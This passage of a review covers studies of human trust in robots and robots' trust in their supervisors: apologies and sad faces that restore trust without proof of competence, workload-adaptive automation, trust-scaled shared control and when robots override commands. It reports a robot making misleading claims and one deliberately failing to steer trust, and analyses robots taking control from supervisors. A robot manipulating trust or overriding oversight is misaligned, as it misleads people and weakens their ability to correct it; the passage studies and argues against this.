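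The robot also persuaded people by saying "This exit is closer", although its exit was about as far away as the marked one. People generally accepted this without checking. None of the successful messages gave real evidence that the robot had become a better guide, and the people they persuaded had good reason to doubt the robot.

The evidence on which strategy works best is mixed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot that apologized and accepted the blame did better than one that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation study in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot. That is closer to the result in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, where denial had a slight advantage.

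### A sad face and a second chance

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* tracked trust through a robot's successes, failures and apologies. Thirty Virginia Tech students each worked for 90 to 120 minutes with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage.

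In each task, the robot first succeeded and looked glad. Then it failed, put on a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. Students filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire at each stage. Their average trust before working with the robot was 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
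| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. However, the robot gave the same apology after every failure, so there was no comparison group to show how much trust would have recovered without one. Some of the increase may be due to annoyance wearing off.

In the fetching task, students' ratings on individual questions about the robot's warmth and communication rose from the mid-60s after the failure to the high 70s after the apology, higher than before they met it. Their ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. So they mostly distinguished a pleasant robot from a capable one, unlike the students with the attentive dog. But their competence ratings still rose by about ten points, although the robot had only apologized in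 between.

Reactions also varied with people's attitudes to robots. Trust fell further after the first apology among the five students who had been most negative about robots at the start. Several of the sceptics said that on a noisy building site, with little time, they would rather the robot fixed the problem. The study didn't test its recommendation to back up apologies with evidence.

### After the second failure

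After one failure, 27 students (90%) would have given the robot another similar task, and after two, 19 (63%) would have. Even 63% is high for a robot that had failed at both kinds of work.

Other research suggests that apologies become less effective when a robot keeps making mistakes. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot made repeated mistakes and none of the four strategies restored trust to its original level. They add that trust may not have had enough time to recover between mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all work less well as failures accumulate.

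*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which a robot that failed twice lost more trust if it had promised to improve after the first failure than if it had said nothing about it. The paper also cites evidence that people trusted a robot more when it tried to repair its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

This is somewhat reassuring, because it means people eventually stop believing a robot that keeps apologizing. But they need repeated failures to learn from. A robot that fails at 10% of its jobs, independently each time, has only a 26% chance of failing at least twice in its first ten jobs. If failures are rare and serious, the first one after an apology may injure somebody.

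### Human-like robots and long acquaintance

A human-like appearance could have the same effect as a friendly manner, by making a robot seem to understand more than it does, but the evidence is inconsistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites Agrawal and Williams, who found that people more often obeyed a robot security guard if they perceived it as more human-like, though obeying a guard isn't the same as trusting its judgement. It also cites a study in which people given a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. In Booth and colleagues' field experiment, the disguise changed the robot's apparent job rather than how human it looked, and the guide in the smoke was a machine with lights and pointers for arms.

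There is even less evidence about long-term relationships with robots. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people* explains that long-term studies tend to be small and exploratory because recruiting for them is hard. Engagement dropped during the month that Jain and colleagues' robot spent in children's homes, which suggests that a robot's appeal can fade, but this is little evidence about adults' trust in a machine they are supervising.

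Unlike a friendly manner, long acquaintance can give people good reasons to trust a robot. A supervisor who has watched a robot arm pick apples for a season knows a lot about how well it picks them, unless they stopped watching closely months ago.

### When manner sets the autonomy level

Suppose a site manager lets the brick-fetching robot work unsupervised whenever trust in it is at least 60 out of 100, an invented cutoff. Based on the students' average ratings, the robot would be supervised after the failure, when trust was 57.0, and unsupervised again after the apology, when trust was 65.6. The same would happen in the counting task. In both cases, the robot would go back to working alone without having done any job correctly since its mistake.

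If a robot's manner can raise trust without making the robot more competent, any rule that grants autonomy according to trust can give it more autonomy than it deserves. The robot that deliberately dropped bottles planned its effect on trust, but this can also happen without a plan. A designer who adds a sad face to make a robot more pleasant could loosen its supervision by accident. It would be safer to restore autonomy only after the robot has done some jobs correctly under supervision, however sincere it sounds.

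Making robots cold could also be harmful, because people may die if they ignore a robot that is a good guide. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. The Georgia Tech Research Institute adds that people often stay put when an alarm sounds, or pass a nearby emergency exit to reach a familiar one. A robot with a commanding manner might get them moving, and it would deserve their trust if its directions were good.

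Social signals can also help without changing trust. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* describes eyes that look towards where the robot will move next, which helps people direct their attention. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups in that study. Someone working beside an orchard arm benefits from knowing where it will reach next, whether or not they trust it.

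An apology can be informative in the same way if the robot apologizes only when it detects a mistake. The supervisor then knows which jobs to check, and can tell from a failure without an apology that the robot missed its own error.

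## Should a robot take more control when its supervisor is overloaded or mistaken?

Supervisors make mistakes too, so a robot may also need to estimate how far it can trust them with a particular task. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, divide this trust into competence (whether the person can do the task) and willingness (whether they will). A low estimate can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

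| What is wrong | How long it lasts | Evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor steers the arm badly | Weeks or months | Their record over many jobs | More steering help by default, or training |
| The supervisor is overloaded | Minutes | Workload signals, neglected tasks | Take over some of the other work, then give it back |
| One command is mistaken | Seconds | The command conflicts with what the robot senses | Query that command and obey the next as usual |

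A skilled picker who gives one wrong instruction is still skilled, and an overloaded one may be working as well as ever ten minutes later. A robot that combines skill, mistakes and workload into one score could keep withholding control long after the reason for doing so has gone.

### Overloaded in what way?

*SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes a system that responds to overload. The system grew out of Heard's doctoral work at Vanderbilt University. *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* (Heard, 2019) describes a workload estimator developed there using data from two experiments, one with people supervising robots and one with people working alongside them.

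The estimator divides workload into five components: cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech. If an alarm sounds while a supervisor is giving urgent instructions by radio, a system that uses these separate estimates can detect that hearing and speech are the problem and replace the sound with a light. A system that measured only mental effort might automate a task instead, which would leave the supervisor still trying to talk over the alarm.

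A chest strap measures heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing and posture, and a microphone picks up background noise and the speed, loudness and pitch of the person's speech. Every five seconds, a separate neural network for each component produces an estimate from the last 30 seconds of data. The software also needs the person's current task as an input, because it uses a model of how demanding each task is. It treats the person as working at the screen they last touched and the one nearest to it.

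The five estimates add up to an overall workload from 0 to 62. Hearing and speech contribute at most 4 points each, so a person could be unable to take in any more speech and still have a moderate overall score. Another network uses the last three sets of estimates to predict the person's performance a minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The system then changes its autonomy by simple rules:

- If the last three estimates show overload, or predicted performance is below 0.70, it automates every task that the person isn't working on.
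- If the last three show underload, or predicted performance is above 0.85, it gives all the tasks back.

Waiting for three estimates prevents the system from switching back and forth at every reading, which would add to the person's work. It also delays the switch by at least ten seconds after the first sign of overload.

The system can also change how it communicates. It avoids visual messages when the person's eyes are overloaded. If the person is talking or listening, it holds a sound back for five seconds, then uses only a visual message if they are still busy. It can let people answer radio requests by voice so they don't have to walk over and use a mouse.

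### What happened in the pilot

Heard and colleagues tested this with 18 people using an expanded version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which simulates supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. People had to keep a target centred with a joystick, correct faults on lights and gauges, manage fuel and answer the radio. Each task had its own screen, and the screens were spread out so that people had to walk between them. Workload rose and fell over 52.5 minutes.

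Ten people had no help from the system. The other eight spent half the trial with both automation and changes in communication, and the other half with only one of these, so only four people received each kind of help on its own. The table shows the periods of overload.

| | No help | Automation only | Communication only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time fuel was in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
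| Light and gauge faults corrected | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Seconds to answer the radio | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Overall performance (0–1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

People with any kind of help performed better overall than people with none, but those with both kinds did worse than those with either kind alone, and managed fuel worse than people with no help. With groups this small, that could easily be chance, and Heard and colleagues report no significance tests for performance. They found that people with the system rated their workload significantly lower during overload (15.2 compared with 18.7, on a scale from 6 to 30), although a questionnaire at the end showed no difference.

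Two of the measures also favour the system. The software counted any spoken answer to the radio as correct. Overall performance is an average over only the tasks the person still has, so it can rise when the system takes away a task they were doing badly, even if they do no better at the rest. The comparison between "communication only" and "no help" avoids the second problem, because both groups kept the same tasks.

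Still, the basic rule is sensible. The system takes over only tasks the person has left unattended, so it never takes control from someone using the joystick or decides that a command is wrong. But it doesn't help with the task that is overloading them, a limitation Heard and colleagues planned to address. It also leaves the automated tasks with little supervision, much as in the flight simulation where Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants missed the machine's failures.

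### More control for people who are easy to follow

In *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested a controller that evaluates people's commands. People used a joystick to guide a load hanging from a simulated crane through a maze. Because the load swung like a pendulum, they only drew the path they wanted, and software calculated how to move the crane and winch so that the load followed about a second later.

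After each maze, the software measures the deviation $\delta_i$, which is how far the load strayed from the requested path. It then updates its trust in the person, $\tau$, which can range from 0.1 to 1:

$$\tau_i=\tau_{i-1}+\gamma\,P(\delta_i)$$

$P(\delta_i)$ is the probability of such a deviation given this person's earlier ones, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. Broad and colleagues intend trust to fall when the load strays far. But the printed formula can't be the whole rule, because a fixed $\gamma$ would move everybody's trust in the same direction, and in the experiment some people's trust rose while others' fell. The probability also measures how typical a deviation is rather than how small, so an exceptionally good run is as improbable as an exceptionally bad one.

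Trust then determines how much of the person's input gets through. The software multiplies the speed they ask for by $\tau$ and filters out movements faster than a cutoff frequency, in cycles per second:

$$\omega=2.9\,\tau^3+0.1$$

| Trust in the person | Share of requested speed | Fastest back-and-forth movement that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 3 per second |
| 0.5 | 50% | About 1 every 2 seconds |
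| 0.1 | 10% | About 1 every 10 seconds |

The idea is that experts make quick movements for good reasons, while a beginner's quick movements are mostly overshoots and corrections.

Broad and colleagues recruited 22 people and removed two who had misunderstood the task. After three practice mazes, the other 20 did 15 mazes of increasing difficulty, during which the software's trust level stayed fixed for half of them and kept changing for the rest. In the hardest mazes, the controller needed significantly less effort to follow people in the group with changing trust. The difference was not significant in the easy or medium mazes.

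"Work" here means how hard the software had to move the crane and winch. The researchers compared only this outcome, not collisions or finishing times, and they acknowledge that slowing people's input can delay the task. A controller that slows everything down will also tend to do less work. Work fell both for the seven people whose trust rose and for the three whose trust fell, which suggests that slowing wasn't the only cause. But it also fell in the group with fixed trust, so practice may explain much of the improvement.

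A smooth command can also be a bad one, since a person who steers a load gently and steadily into a wall is still very easy to follow.

### ATTUNE: attention, intent and performance in one score

Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues (2024), in *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators*, use more evidence about the person. Their model estimates, moment by moment, how far a robot should trust someone who is driving it remotely. It combines three scores from 0 to 1:

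- **Attention** ($A$) is high when the operator's head faces the screen. It drops steeply once the head turns more than 17 degrees away.
- **Intent** ($I$) is high when the driving suggests that the operator is making for the team's goal.
- **Performance** ($P$) is high when the robot's path is close to the ideal one, as far as the software knows.

$$\text{trust}=\begin{cases}0.30A+0.55I+0.15P & \text{head within 17°}\\ 0.50A+0.35I+0.15P & \text{head beyond 17°}\end{cases}$$

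The model then adjusts trust based on what the operator has done. Inspecting a target adds 0.033 and a collision subtracts 0.2, so about six inspections offset one collision.

Suppose intent and performance are both 0.9. The formula gives a trust of 0.91 when the operator's head is at 16 degrees, but 0.49 when it is at 18 degrees. Such a sharp drop makes sense if the operator has stopped watching while driving, but not if they have glanced at a map on a second screen.

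To test ATTUNE, Petousakis and colleagues replayed recordings of people driving a robot around a simulated disaster site. They compared the model's ranking of the operators with one based on speed, collisions and completed inspections, and with their own judgement of the driving. The rankings mostly agreed, with exceptions such as an operator who had collided with something but ranked in the middle, and another who had a clean record but ranked lower than expected.

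This agreement is partly automatic, because collisions and inspections count towards both the score and the ranking that the researchers checked it against. The researchers had also picked weights that spread the scores out evenly. Most importantly, the score never changed what a robot did. Petousakis and colleagues suggest using it to switch on a safer driving mode or to tell someone that the operator may be tired. These responses address different problems, but the score doesn't distinguish a tired operator from an unskilled one.

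### Why the robot has to judge itself as well

A low estimate of the supervisor's performance justifies the robot taking over only if the robot would do better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor can steer an arm past a thick branch 95% of the time when unhurried and 70% when overloaded, while the robot succeeds 60% of the time. The robot should leave the steering to the supervisor even when they are overloaded. It could help more by taking over another task, such as sorting apples, to lighten the supervisor's workload and improve their chances of steering past the branch.

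Interdependence analysis, which Johnson, Bradshaw and co-authors introduced in 2014, identifies who can do each part of a job and who could help, rather than setting one level of autonomy for the whole job. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* also uses each team member's competence and willingness, along with outside factors, to decide whether members should do a task separately or together. For instance, the arm could hold the branch aside while the supervisor picks.

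The robot should also consider how much the supervisor trusts it when deciding whether to take over. A supervisor who doesn't trust the robot may watch it so closely after a takeover that their workload hardly falls. The takeover and the reason the robot gives for it can also change that trust. "I'll do the top branches because you keep missing" and "I'll do the top branches because you prefer the low ones" lead to the same division of work, but people would probably react to them differently.

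Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore propose that a robot should consider how its decisions and its explanations of them will affect the person's trust in it. They designed an experiment in which a person and a software agent rescue victims in an online game. One version of the agent ignores the person's preferences. Another gives people the tasks they like and takes the ones they don't, and a third also explains the allocation before the first mission. In all three versions, people see the allocation before the second mission and can change it. The 2024 paper describes the design but reports no results.

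Preferences are easy to ask about, but they aren't evidence of skill. A supervisor may love using the joystick and still be very bad at it. Choosing explanations for their effect on trust also carries the risk seen in the robot that dropped bottles on purpose, so the robot should choose only among true reasons.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes software that calculates when the benefits of intervening outweigh the drawbacks, taking into account how likely the person is to override it. On a task of holding a quadcopter at the right height, switching control this way performed better than leaving either the person or the software in charge throughout. But a person who is likely to override a robot isn't necessarily likely to be right.

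### The correct command that looks like a mistake

A supervisor is most useful when they have information the robot lacks, which is also when their commands differ most from the robot's own plan. Suppose someone driving a robot through a damaged building sees on the video that the floor ahead is sagging. They steer it away from the target, take a longer route and look aside to check a floor plan. The robot's map still shows the direct route as best.

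If ATTUNE scored intent at 0.1 and performance at 0.2 for this detour, and the operator's head was at 18 degrees, trust would be about 0.10. A robot that gave people control in proportion to this score would take control away from an operator who was doing everything right. Broad and colleagues' crane has a similar weakness. If someone steps under the load and a half-trusted operator jerks the joystick to avoid them, the software halves the movement's speed and filters out most of the jerk.

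*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns in general terms that a mismatch between the behavior the software expects from people and their actual behavior may reduce both performance and the person's authority. Its method estimates how the person is reasoning as they work and adapts the robot's help accordingly. This should help with people who are inexperienced or take shortcuts. Whether it would help with someone who has seen the sagging floor is less clear, because the error is then in the robot's model of the building.

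A calculation with invented numbers shows how common such false alarms could be. Suppose that of 1,000 commands, 20 are mistaken, 10 are unusual but correct, and 970 are ordinary. The robot flags 16 of the mistaken commands, 8 of the unusual ones and about 10 (1%) of the ordinary ones. Of these 34 flagged commands, 16 (47%) are mistaken. If obeying a mistaken command loses 2 points and blocking an unusual but correct one loses 8, overriding every flagged command saves 32 points but loses at least 64.

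The robot does much better if it explains its concern and lets the supervisor decide. If people withdraw 90% of their mistaken commands and 10% of their correct ones after a warning, about 18 of the 34 commands remain, and fewer than 2 of those are mistaken. A command that the supervisor repeats after hearing the robot's reason therefore deserves far more weight than the original. The robot in the transmission experiments treated a repeated order just like the first. Warnings only work if there is time to give them and the supervisor is not too overloaded to consider them.

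Some designs avoid the problem by giving the person control whenever they use it. In *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026), a robot carries out a learned skill by itself until the operator moves the input device. The software then blends the two movements:

$$v=(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,v_{\text{person}}$$

The operator's authority, $\alpha$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the size of their movement. A sudden, forceful correction therefore gets more authority, whereas the crane software would weaken it. The paper also suggests that such interventions could help identify where the robot's skill was inadequate and improve it. The robot would then learn from a correction instead of lowering its rating of the person. However, a panicked or accidental shove also gets full authority.

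Wrongly overruling people can have lasting effects. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review that covers rehabilitation robots, warns that often overriding users can erode their sense of control and lead to learned helplessness. A supervisor affected this way might stop correcting the robot, which could then misinterpret the lack of corrections as satisfaction.

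### Safeguards, tested and untested

| Safeguard | Weakness | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| A stop command that no estimate can override | Stopping may be dangerous in itself | Not tested |
| The person agrees to each transfer | Gives a busy person more decisions | Tested with 24 pilots |
| Notice before a transfer | There may be no time for it | Tested only in combination with agreement |
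| The robot takes only unattended tasks | No help with the task in hand | Used in Heard and colleagues' pilot, but not compared with an alternative |
| The person can edit the division of work | Takes time and attention | Part of Centeio Jorge and colleagues' planned study |

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared asking for an operator's agreement with taking over a task automatically. Twenty-four US Army aviators did a version of the NASA simulation on one screen. When their estimated workload was too high, the software either suggested automating a particular task or automated it without asking. In the second case, the aviators could not refuse or take the task back. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change.

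At random moments, the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions, such as which tasks the software had recently automated.

| | Suggested, no panel | Forced, no panel | Suggested, panel | Forced, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The aviators understood the situation significantly better when they had agreed to the transfers, and their trust was also higher on the combined measures. Some of the gain in understanding is unsurprising, because people are likely to remember a switch they have just flipped.

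The panel increased workload, and Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving it off by default. They also write in their summary that prediction was better without the panel, but the averages in their table show it was worse. The panel may therefore be more useful than they suggest, at least for people with attention to spare.

The experiment's software calculated workload from the known demands of the tasks, not from sensors on the pilots. A system that estimated workload from heartbeat and voice would probably make more ill-timed transfers, so the right to refuse them would matter more. The experiment also did not test a version that announced each transfer a few seconds ahead and then made it anyway, which would have separated the effect of notice from that of consent. A pilot who has passed out cannot consent, so an aircraft may still need some forced transfers.

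A robot should obey a stop command without first estimating the person's state or reliability, even if the command comes from a novice, an exhausted supervisor or someone whose last ten commands were wrong. If an orchard arm can safely hold still, an unnecessary stop delays it by a few seconds, but ignoring a necessary one could injure somebody. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, as it is for a car on a highway or a crane with a swinging load, the command should start the safest available way of coming to rest.

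Designers could apply the same reasoning to the other controls. When a robot rates its supervisor as unreliable, it might weaken commands to go faster or reach further, but pass on at full strength commands to slow down or back away, as long as the way back is clear. Broad and colleagues' filter weakens both kinds of command equally.
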